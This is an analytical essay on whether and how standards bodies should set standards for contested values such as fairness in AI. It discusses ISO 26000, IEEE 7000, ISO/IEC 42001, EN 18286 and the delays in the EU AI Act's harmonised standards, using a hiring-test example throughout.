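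Agreements that leave the reasons open may still break down over new cases, as Stix and Maas acknowledge. Suppose a photographer uses AI to remove a lamp post from a picture. A committee member who wants marks to prevent deception may think this picture doesn't need one, while a member who wants to trace what particular models produce will want it marked. They never had to agree on what marks were for, so their agreement doesn't settle the case.

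A committee can limit the damage by restricting the clause to kinds of case it knows the camps agree on, and by listing the lamp post as undecided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests a way to find such cases, though for training AI models: give the same cases to people who favour different principles, and look for those on which they choose the same answer. If the camps later disagree about a new case, the old cases remain settled. Camps that agree on a principle can also disagree about new cases.

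Stix and Maas raise the more troubling possibility that early agreement on one policy cuts short the conversation that would have led both camps to prefer another. A list of undecided cases at least gives the camps a reason to keep talking.

### The costs of having no standard

People can talk about responsible AI for years without noticing that they disagree. Stix and Maas warn against agreeing on statements such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which can hide tensions without leading to any policy. Drafting a standard makes disagreement harder to miss because someone has to specify the test, the threshold and the exceptions. For example, a laboratory told to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" needs to know which systems those are. This argument supports drafting a standard more than publishing one, since a committee can learn where its members disagree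 from a draft it never publishes. Finding a disagreement also may not resolve it, as the failure of the Do Not Track browser signal suggests.

Waiting also lets company practice become the standard where no public one exists. In hiring, for example, the largest test seller's measure of fairness may end up in customers' contracts and auditors' checklists, and later committees would then have to start from it. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) discusses the worry among critics of AI regulation that standards create barriers for new companies and strengthen incumbents. But incumbents also benefit when everyone copies their private practice. The same firms may well dominate the committee, so a public standard could end up with similar content. Even then, the committee must try to resolve sustained opposition and hear appeals, which a company acting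 alone need not do.

Regulators also need something to check products against under laws already in force. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, much like the clause above. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities may interpret the duty differently, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* points out.

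The European Commission finalised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty took effect. Providers that sign the code can rely on it to show compliance, so it serves a similar purpose to a harmonised standard, though it isn't one. Without it, each provider would have had to guess what each authority would accept. Waiting for agreement about the value doesn't help a committee in this position, because the authorities will apply some interpretation of it anyway. Legislators may, however, have left the duty vague to avoid making a choice themselves.

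### General methods and sector thresholds

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Piercosma Bisconti and Marcello Galisai (2026), of Sapienza University of Rome, defend European AI standards but concede much of what sceptics say about testing. They describe evaluation practices as immature. Benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in performance. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, and providers update their models frequently, so a single evaluation at launch isn't enough.

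They still consider standards necessary, because otherwise "every provider would need to invent its own proof of adequacy" and assessors would struggle to compare the results. They propose that general standards cover methods and evidence, including how to analyse hazards, which families of tests to run, what to log and how to document the work. Standards for particular sectors would set the thresholds, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation may be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. For example, a standard for hospital triage could take a general robustness test and add minimum rates for detecting sick patients and clearing healthy ones, while a rail standard could use the same test with different limits. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

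Variation between runs seems to rule out reproducible tests, so it needs a different solution. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as "stability of measured properties" rather than identical outputs. The tester first fixes the software versions and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) and takes a baseline measurement. The tester then varies the conditions in ways that reflect real use and reports how much the result changes.

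Suppose two systems each examine the same 1,000 scans five times, and every scan shows a tumour. The first system misses 41, 39, 40, 42 and 38 tumours, though not always the same ones. The second misses 20, 70, 30, 60 and 20. Both miss 40 on average. If the standard allows each run to differ from the average by up to five misses, only the first system's miss rate is reproducible. Both systems would fail a rule requiring identical outputs and pass one based only on the average.

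This is a sensible way to make a test reliable, but it doesn't make the test valid, so a sector committee still has to choose a conception as well as a threshold. Bisconti and Galisai note that social expectations help determine how much error a sector can tolerate, but they don't explain what its committee should do when those expectations conflict. They also report no trial in which independent laboratories followed their procedure and compared results.

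### Getting an early standard revised

Critics also object that committees seldom revise early standards on schedule. If the critics are right, the mistakes that early drafters expect to fix later will stay. Collingridge's work gives some reason to take this objection seriously. Genus and Stirling report that he thought competition, dogmatic experts and scale, as well as entrenchment, made it harder for people to respond to errors. Standards committees have similar problems. After a standard is published, committee members return to their other work, and certified firms are reluctant to earn their certificates again.

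Drafters can make revision easier from the start. If the thresholds are in separate sector standards, a hospital committee can change its own without reopening the general method. Bisconti and Galisai also want providers to decide in advance which changes to a product will trigger a new evaluation. A committee could adopt a similar rule for its own text and begin a revision when, say, one assessment in ten involves an undecided case.

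It could also give the standard an expiry date. In the EU, firms that would lose the presumption of conformity when the standard lapsed would probably press the committee to renew it unchanged. But they would have to ask for the renewal, and opponents would have a chance to object. Without an expiry date, the standard stays in force even if the committee does nothing.

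## The case for standardising procedures instead of the value itself

A committee can avoid choosing a definition of fairness by writing a process standard. Such a standard can require a company to identify the values that its product affects, discuss them with the people concerned, document its decisions and monitor the results, without defining those values.

In the hiring example, the company that sells the test would have to record which definition of fairness it used and why. A competitor could use the other definition and still conform to the standard. People who disagree about fairness can often accept this, because the standard rejects neither definition. But applicants gain little if both companies document their choices and still sell bad tests.

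Procedures also involve some value judgements, since a committee has to decide whom a company must consult and which harms it must look for. Supporters of this approach hope that people will agree on these questions more easily than on the value itself.

### ISO 26000: guidance without certificates

ISO 26000, published in 2010, gives guidance on social responsibility, roughly an organisation's responsibility for its effects on society and the environment. It advises organisations to work out which issues matter in their own case, talk to the people affected and take the results into account in how they operate. It contains no requirements, and ISO warns that any offer to certify an organisation against it "would be a misrepresentation of its intent and purpose".

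ISO's consumer policy committee first recommended a stricter option, a management system standard. This is a process standard for a whole organisation, which has to set objectives, assign responsibilities, keep records, check the results and improve. Auditors can certify companies against some of these standards. But an ISO advisory group that included labour, environmental groups and developing countries recommended guidance only. According to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, the group thought that ISO lacked "the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations", which it saw as a job for governments, and wanted ISO to stay away from issues that only politics could resolve.

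Scholars have added two other explanations. Bijlmakers and van Calster think a certifiable standard would have been hard to agree on because the concept had not matured enough. Hahn thinks ISO partly wanted to stop companies from using a certificate as a facade.

Even the guidance took five years to develop. The work involved eight international meetings, more than 25,000 written comments and 450 experts from 99 countries and 40 international organisations, according to ISO's *The rise of being "social"*. ISO's Secretary-General, Rob Steele, confirmed in an interview that the working group was the largest in ISO's history (ISO, 2010). International associations of businesses, unions, consumers and campaigners helped to draft the text but had no vote. The group's leaders reviewed comments from all 42 of these associations before sending the draft to its final stage (ISO, 2010).

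The national bodies' vote on the draft of ISO 26000 in February 2010 was close. 26k-estimation (2010), a website that analysed the results, reported that 86 of the 105 bodies with voting rights took part. Sixty voted in favour, 18 voted against and eight abstained. Abstentions didn't count, so the draft had 77% of the vote and needed 75%. It would have failed if two supporters had changed sides. China, India and Russia voted against it, while Germany and the UK abstained. Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling, the ISO 26000 standard* reports that India feared developed countries would use the standard as a trade barrier, and that autocratic governments feared activists would use it to demand accountability from them. By the final vote in September, support had risen to 94% of the countries voting, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *ISO 26000 for CSR approved for publication*.

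A dispute over the precautionary principle helps to explain why a document that nobody has to follow drew such strong objections. The principle is, roughly, that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against a serious threat. Delegates argued over whether the text should make such action depend on its cost-effectiveness. Laux and colleagues report that some governments worried that their experts' positions might count as state practice and so help to create international law. The experts were formally independent, but they began to respond to their governments' interests. In the end, the text mostly kept to principles that states already accepted. Leaving out requirements made agreement possible, but the committee still had disputes about values.

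### IEEE 7000: from a value to a system requirement

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, applies the procedural approach to the design of a single product. It sets out a process for turning stakeholders' values into system requirements. A company designing software that scores recorded job interviews, for example, could follow this process, but its project team and the people they consult would have to identify the values themselves.

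1. The team describes how and where employers will use the software, and identifies the people it will affect. These include recruiters and applicants, and also the applicants whom the software rejects.
2. The team asks these people or their representatives what good and harm the software might do, how it might affect people's character, and which duties it might breach. (The three questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics.) Applicants object that the company could keep their recordings for years. The team lists privacy as a value, decides that it means control over one's own recording, and ranks it against the other values on the list.
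3. The team writes a requirement for the value, that applicants can have their recordings deleted after the hiring decision. It then derives a system requirement: the software shall delete the recording, and every score based on it, within 30 days of a request.
4. The team looks for ways in which the design could break this requirement. It finds that backup copies would survive a deletion, and changes the backup system.
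5. Throughout the project, the team keeps records of these decisions and tells stakeholders how it dealt with their concerns.

The team has turned a vague value into a requirement that an outsider can test by requesting a deletion, waiting 30 days and looking for the file. In effect, it has written a property standard for one product. But another team, hearing mainly from employers who worry about leaks, might take privacy to mean secrecy and require encryption, and its software might keep every recording forever. Both teams could conform to IEEE 7000, so the result depends heavily on whom the company invites in the second step.

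### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first management system standard for AI, and companies can be certified against it, unlike ISO 26000. A company must adopt an AI policy, set objectives, and assess and treat risks. The standard repeatedly mentions fairness, explainability and environmental impact, but Laux and colleagues found that it leaves the value choices to the company. For example, the company "shall define and document requirements for data quality". It must record where its data came from, how people labelled them and what biases they may contain, but the standard sets no limit on bias.

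The same ISO subcommittee's technical reports also leave key terms undefined. Its 2021 report on bias describes several measures of fairness but does not define fairness, stating that it depends too much on social and ethical context. Another report suggests that an AI system automating a human activity should not perform worse than humans, but does not specify whether "worse" means slower, less accurate or less reliable.

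The EU has gone further by giving a process standard legal effect. EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, became the first standard cited under the AI Act when the European Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records. Its main users are providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools.

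Under EN 18286, a provider must work out which legal requirements apply to its AI systems, write a strategy for meeting them and make named people responsible. It must also control each system's design, testing, data and suppliers, then monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares the standard with ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, and the organisation can select which of the listed controls it applies. An auditor using EN 18286 checks whether the provider's procedures keep each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the AI Act.

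The October 2025 draft, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a broader definition of harm than ISO and the IEC's general guide to safety. It adds "interference with the fundamental rights" of people, so it can cover an applicant who loses a job offer to a biased test but stays healthy. To judge how severe such a harm is, the provider considers how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it and whether the victims are under 18, among other things. The draft attaches no numbers to any of these. It suggests that providers check their work by consulting affected people, testing in real conditions or bringing in independent experts. (Another new European standard, EN 18274:2026, sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, as EVS's *Teataja 2026 0817* (2026) notes, so committees can also standardise who makes the judgement.)

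EN 18286 aims to cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the legal provisions listed in its Annex ZA. The standard does not supply the substance of the Act's requirements on risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), human oversight (Article 14) or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, have assigned these to separate standards, which have been delayed.

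Until the Commission cites those standards, a provider must show in some other way that it meets the remaining requirements. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that carries out an in-depth risk assessment and then uses a technical solution developed in-house. That may work well for falls, which people can recognise. If the seller of a hiring test did the same for fairness, it would be choosing its own definition.

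CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) nevertheless promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". A consumer could easily take this to mean that someone has checked whether the product is fair. The safeguards may well be stronger, though, and the consumer organisation ANEC took part in the drafting from the start.

The word "quality" can be misunderstood in a similar way. In EN 18286 it means meeting regulatory requirements, whereas in ordinary quality management it also covers what customers expect. The Act imposes the Article 17 duty only on providers of high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues argue that if another provider gets certified without declaring what it is measuring itself against, the certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement". They estimate that about 47% of the clauses would still work normally for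 such a provider, 37% would need reinterpretation and 16% would lose their content. This admission is more credible because they work for BSI, which sells these certificates.

High-risk providers avoid this problem because they have a law to comply with, but that law also contains contested concepts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a finding by the Commission's research centre that no other product standards of this type have had to integrate fundamental rights, which poses a new kind of challenge for the bodies that assess conformity. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that standards can encourage good practice but cannot certify that a system complies with fundamental rights. A process standard is easier to defend if its certificate claims only that good practice was followed.

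### Ethical disclosure by default

Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use of a system then decide what is acceptable. These people could include the organisation using the system, the individuals it affects, campaign groups, regulators and courts. Laux and colleagues don't want standards bodies to make these value choices, and they also object to leaving them to AI providers, which have commercial interests in the outcome and no public mandate to choose.

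A provider would have to run a common set of tests, including several measures of fairness, and publish all the results. It would also have to disclose its impact assessments, how it selected its model, and any other records of ethical decisions. Under a pure process standard, the seller of the hiring test could define fairness as equal pass rates among equally qualified applicants, record that choice, and never mention that only 50% of those who pass in group B are qualified, against 80% in group A. Under the proposal, an employer would see both results before buying the test, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could see them too. They might still disagree about whether the test is fair, but they would have the same results to discuss.

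The case for standardising procedures draws on EU non-discrimination law, where courts rarely set general thresholds and instead decide case by case what equality requires. Standard statistics would make the evidence consistent across cases, while judges would still draw their own conclusions. Hospitals and universities handle many ethical dilemmas similarly, through local committees.

This is better than letting each provider choose in private, but it depends on local decision-makers who can use the information. An employer that buys a hiring test is closer to the applicants than the seller is, but it may care more about cheap recruitment than about their chances. An applicant may have a right to see the test results but not know what to do with them. Laux and colleagues themselves warn that when standards leave hard questions open, frontline users can be blamed for systems they did not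 design. Disclosure reduces that risk only if those users can refuse the system or demand changes to it.

The committee also has to decide which tests everyone must run. If it leaves out, for example, the share of passes that are deserved, few people will ask about it. Choosing the tests is easier than choosing a single definition of fairness, because the committee can include each camp's favourite measure. The choice is harder for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for thousands of tasks, because nobody can test every measure on every task.

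### The criticism of box-ticking

The main objection to process standards is that a company can follow every step and still produce a harmful system. The seller of the hiring test might meet applicants, list fairness among its values, measure the gap between 80% and 50%, decide that the gap is tolerable and review the decision every year. An auditor would find records of every step and have no grounds to refuse a certificate.

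In *The Audit Society* (1997), the best-known account of this problem, the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors had increasingly moved from examining an organisation's work to examining its internal systems for controlling that work. This makes audits cheaper and lets one auditor cover many kinds of organisation. But organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Some create a compliance department that produces documents while everyone else carries on as before. In others, the work gets worse because staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record. Either way, the audit reassures outsiders, who then ask fewer questions.

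A European case involving breast implants shows how much an auditor can miss by checking a company's procedures without testing its product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company hid the silicone before the auditors' announced visits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the devices themselves, although it had to act on evidence that they might not comply. This was fraud, so it doesn't show that a company can do harm while honestly following the steps. A laboratory could at least determine what was in the implants, but no laboratory test can determine whether a gap of 30 percentage points is fair.

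### Does certification change outcomes?

Power's argument is mostly about how audits work, and it doesn't establish how often certified companies do better than others. Studies of companies certified to older management system standards have found more encouraging results than his account might suggest.

David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They were also more likely to report no compensable injuries, but Levine and Toffel found no clear change in injury costs. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied about 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their air pollution more than the others.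 Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel later estimated that certification to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard, reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth.

The last study also found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore exaggerate the benefit, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this.

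Outside checks may matter too. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) examined Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme that set codes of environmental practice but at the time had no independent audits or real penalties. Its members improved more slowly than comparable companies outside it. This is a reason to be wary of process standards that companies check only for themselves, although one programme cannot prove that the lack of audits caused the slower improvement.

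All of these studies measured outcomes that people already knew how to count, such as injuries and tonnes of pollution. A safety manager can also see whether accidents are falling and change the procedure if they are not. With fairness or privacy, the researcher and the manager would each have to decide which conception of the value to use before counting anything. The evidence therefore supports process standards most strongly where a property standard would also be feasible. For contested values, it shows only that certified procedures sometimes have a real effect in other areas.

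### Records for a later standard

Supporters of process standards can answer the box-ticking objection by pointing to the records these standards produce. Suppose 200 companies sell hiring tests and each documents its measure of fairness, its threshold and the complaints it receives. After five years, a committee might find that 170 of them use one of two measures, and that complaints are much more common when the gap between groups exceeds a certain size. It could then use these records, instead of the anecdotes it would otherwise have to start from, to write a test method and perhaps a pass mark that excludes the worst products.

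A drafting committee can learn from companies' records only if they are comparable and available outside the company. If one company reports pass rates for qualified applicants, another reports average scores and a third describes its "commitment to fairness" in prose, the committee can't compare their results. Common tests and public reporting of the kind that Laux and colleagues propose would meet both conditions. Incident reports under the AI Act may also help, since companies must send them to authorities, and serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

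ISO 26000 shows that a later property standard may not follow automatically. Twelve years after ISO 26000 was published, the ISO subcommittee on AI called it a "fundamental source" in a report on ethical and societal concerns. But the subcommittee declined to advocate any particular set of values, and listed human rights treaties and schools of ethics for organisations to consider. ISO had deliberately left requirements out of ISO 26000, so companies using it had no common tests to run and built up no shared body of results. A committee that hopes to write a property standard later should therefore specify from the beginning what companies must measure and publish, even if it does not define a good result.

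## The case that standards bodies should not decide value questions

Some legal scholars and consumer groups argue that private technical committees have no mandate to choose a definition of fairness, because choosing between conceptions of a right is a political act. They add that technical progress cannot give committees this mandate. They therefore disagree both with people who want committees to wait and with people who want them to draft early, since both groups assume that a standards committee may make the choice once the conditions are right.

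In the hiring example, 12 unqualified people from group B pass or fail depending on which definition of fairness a standards committee chooses. If the committee chooses badly, voters can't remove its members as they could remove legislators.

This objection differs from the one made by advocates of waiting. If researchers learned to measure hiring tests perfectly, a committee would be technically ready to set a pass mark, but it would have no more right than before to decide which applicants should bear the errors. The ISO advisory group that opposed a certifiable standard for social responsibility reasoned in much the same way.

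The argument may apply too broadly, because the helmet committees also made a value judgement when they chose their impact limits, and few people think a parliament should have voted on those numbers. A defender of the argument can reply that cyclists want roughly the same thing from a helmet and mostly pay for it themselves, whereas a definition of fairness takes chances from some applicants and gives them to others. But this is a difference of degree, since a weak helmet standard also harms people. The argument is strongest where a standard decides between people with opposing claims.

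### Two versions of the argument

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the best-known version of the argument in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The draft Act stated its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms and left the details to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the real rule-making would arguably happen in these private organisations, which had little experience of fundamental rights. The European Parliament would have no binding veto over the standards. Companies could interpret the law for themselves instead of using the standards, but few would risk it.

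*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) applies the argument to Article 10 of the final Act, which requires providers to look for possible biases in their data and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate certain ones. It describes a dilemma that other commentators had raised. The standards bodies can decide what counts as bias themselves, for which they arguably lack legitimacy, or they can seek consensus among parties with opposing interests, which may be impossible while methods for detecting bias are still unsettled. Better research might make consensus possible, but it would not give the standards bodies the legitimacy to decide for themselves.

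Davis and Schmidt think a European committee has an easier task than ISO because it has EU fundamental rights law to guide it and doesn't need worldwide agreement. They also admit it is easier to criticise the legislators' decision to use standards than to propose something better.

In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks legislators to name the areas in which standards may not underpin EU law, including "the definition of ethical values, or the definition of fundamental rights". Committees could presumably still standardise how to count qualified applicants and calculate pass rates, while a public body decided which rates must be equal and how far they may differ.

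Public bodies have made such choices before. In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted guidelines that generally treated a group's pass rate as evidence of discriminatory impact if it was below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. In the hiring example, 50% of group A and 32% of group B pass, so group B's rate is 64% of group A's. The employer would have had to justify the test. The rule ignores who is qualified, so it matches neither of the two definitions of fairness in the example. A mandate doesn't guarantee a good definition, but voters who disliked this one could at least press elected politicians to change it.

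### The AI Act standards, from request to delay

The AI Act is a good test of the argument because its harmonised standards are the first to address fundamental rights explicitly. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the European Commission asked the two bodies for standards on ten topics, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, later wrote that they would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025).

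The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission replaced its request later that year. According to Davis and Schmidt, in a draft of the new request the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and discouraged them from copying ISO material that might conflict with the Act.

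The committee was late in sending both standards out for public comment. The risk management standard was due out by 12 February 2025 but went out on 7 May 2026 (iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*). The cybersecurity standard went out the same day, more than eight months late (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*).

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment, and then a formal vote of the national standards bodies. If the enquiry went well, the committee would skip the vote and deal with the comments in the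 next version of the standard.

If a trade union comments during the enquiry that a draft does too little about bias, but the national bodies support the draft, the committee can publish it and consider the objection when it revises the standard. By then, companies will have built their procedures around the first version, which creates the lock-in problem. CEN and CENELEC did consult the officially recognised consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations before taking the decision. EN 18286, the quality management standard, seems to have gone to a vote anyway, since iTeh Standards records that one closed on 11 June 2026.

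In July 2026, legislators postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI systems covered by EU product legislation, such as safety components in lifts, have until 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays both in the standards and in setting up the national authorities responsible for enforcing the Act.

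The Commission cited EN 18286 that October, but other standards were still in preparation. The German enquiry on the risk management standard, prEN 18228, ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards institute. As of June 2026, iTeh Standards forecast that this standard would be published on 30 March 2027 and the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, on 12 January 2027. In July 2025, Davis and Schmidt reported that standards on bias and on dataset quality were still being drafted.

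The Commission cited EN 18286 about two and a half months after it was published. If it works as quickly on the risk management standard, the citation will come in mid-June 2027, and the seller of a hiring test will have less than six months to adapt.

### Why the standards are late

Disputes about values explain only part of the delay. The clearest conceptual dispute is over the word "risk". *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that large American technology companies wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act, and that the resulting fight delayed that work by more than a year. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation. An expert who worked on both committees said firms could have used the ISO/IEC definition to "balance off profit against human rights".

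But the AI Act had already settled this question by defining risk in terms of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. The committee seems to have lost the year because some members preferred a different answer from the legislators', perhaps for the understandable reason that one worldwide standard is cheaper to follow than two.

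The delays also had more ordinary causes. In its February 2025 review, the Commission found problems mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the relationship between the standards, and their structure and scope. The cybersecurity standard was late too, although its drafters had decades of earlier security standards to build on.

The draft risk management standard reached the public more than a year late. This delay is even harder to attribute to a dispute over values, because the drafters left the most disputed question, how much risk is acceptable, to providers. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable. The draft makes each provider set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (DIN's *AI Risk Management*).

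The schedule was also unrealistic. A European standard takes six years on average, according to the Commission's own figures. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027, it will have taken less than four years from the original request. The bias standard is the one most likely to have been delayed by an unsettled concept. Davis and Schmidt found that the technical documents CEN and CENELEC had already adopted on data and bias avoid directly addressing what bias is. Advocates of waiting can cite that finding, but they can't treat the whole delay as evidence for their view.

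### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct participants generally may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It counted people who mentioned the committee on their own profiles or whose involvement others had clearly described, and added a few from sources such as conference pages.

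Of the 143 people they identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

The count is incomplete. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership that people claimed online. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in the self-reporting, but consultants might be more likely than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee because doing so can win them clients.

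The European Commission has described the membership in two different ways. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). A year later, replying to the Ombudsman's inquiry, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission didn't say in its reply how many experts answered. Corporate Europe Observatory may also have counted some of the independents as consultants.

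A headcount is a poor measure of influence because national bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". The officially recognised consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations have no vote, but they do have some influence on the drafting. For example, Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards.

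Better representation would improve the drafts, because a union representative may notice a problem that a software company has no reason to look for. But it would not answer Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection. A committee with equal numbers from business, unions and universities would still consist of people whom no voter chose and whom the applicants in group B could not remove.

### Access to the text and to the drafting

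Until recently, people often had to pay to read the harmonised standards that supported EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought a case over toy standards, and on 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. Veale explained to Euronews that the Commission therefore has to grant free access on request (Fortuna, *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*). Veale added that the AI standards were still being made "behind closed doors", which the ruling did not change.

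Without the committee's minutes, a rejected applicant's lawyer can see from the final standard which definition of fairness the committee chose, but not who argued for it or what alternatives the committee considered. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026 that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts because they have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard. It adds that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

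Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that the equivalent rules for its own expert groups would not work here, because those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

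Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected their work to "meaningful substantive review", and was working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more transparent.

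The decision weakens the claim that nobody supervises the committee. It has less bearing on the argument from mandate, because an ombudsman examines how the Commission carries out the tasks legislators have given it, while the critics object that legislators should not have left these choices to standards bodies.

### The defenders' reply

The Commission and other defenders of the system reply that public institutions already make the important decisions. Under EU product legislation since 1985, legislators have set essential requirements and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it. The Parliament and the member states can object to a standard afterwards, and companies can always meet the requirements in some other way.

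The first part of this reply is convincing only if the legislators' aims are specific enough to guide the committee. If legislators require that a toy not endanger children, the committee has little doubt about what to prevent, but when they require that risks to fundamental rights be "acceptable", it largely has to decide for itself which risks qualify.

The Commission's review has a similar limit. It worked well in the dispute over risk, because officials could compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act and see that the two did not match. If a draft standard defined fairness as equal chances for equally qualified applicants, officials could not check that definition the same way, because the Act does not choose between it and its rivals. They might find more than one definition acceptable. The Commission also says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal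 requirements. When the Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission itself decides whether to keep it.

The review criteria may even push a committee to decide value questions. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. A fairness standard could hardly meet these criteria without a measure and a threshold, yet critics say that a private committee should not choose either.

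Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the Ombudsman wrote in opening her inquiry that following them "can be the only way" in practice to demonstrate compliance. That probably overstates what the AI Act requires, since a provider can do so without them, though a small company may not be able to afford the lawyers and tests this takes. Also, only the provider chooses whether to follow a standard. An applicant assessed by a test that follows it never agreed to its definition of fairness and cannot opt out.

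The defenders have a better argument when they ask who would decide instead. If JTC 21 leaves acceptable risk undefined, as it has in the risk management draft, the seller of the hiring test decides what risk is acceptable, and for most high-risk systems the seller also assesses its own compliance. The seller has no public mandate either, and courts could correct its decision only after someone had lost a job offer, discovered why and sued. Keeping value questions out of standards bodies is therefore an improvement only if a public body decides them instead.

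### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission do this by writing "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can write them only if no suitable harmonised standard is available and the standards bodies have refused its request, delivered late, or produced standards that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. It must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. It must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

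For the hiring test, the Commission could specify which pass rates a provider must compare and how large the gap between them may be. Its officials would probably need advice from many of the same experts who sit on JTC 21. But the officials would have to defend the choice under their own names, and governments could vote it down. Those who think only a parliament should define a right would still object, since the Commission is an executive body.

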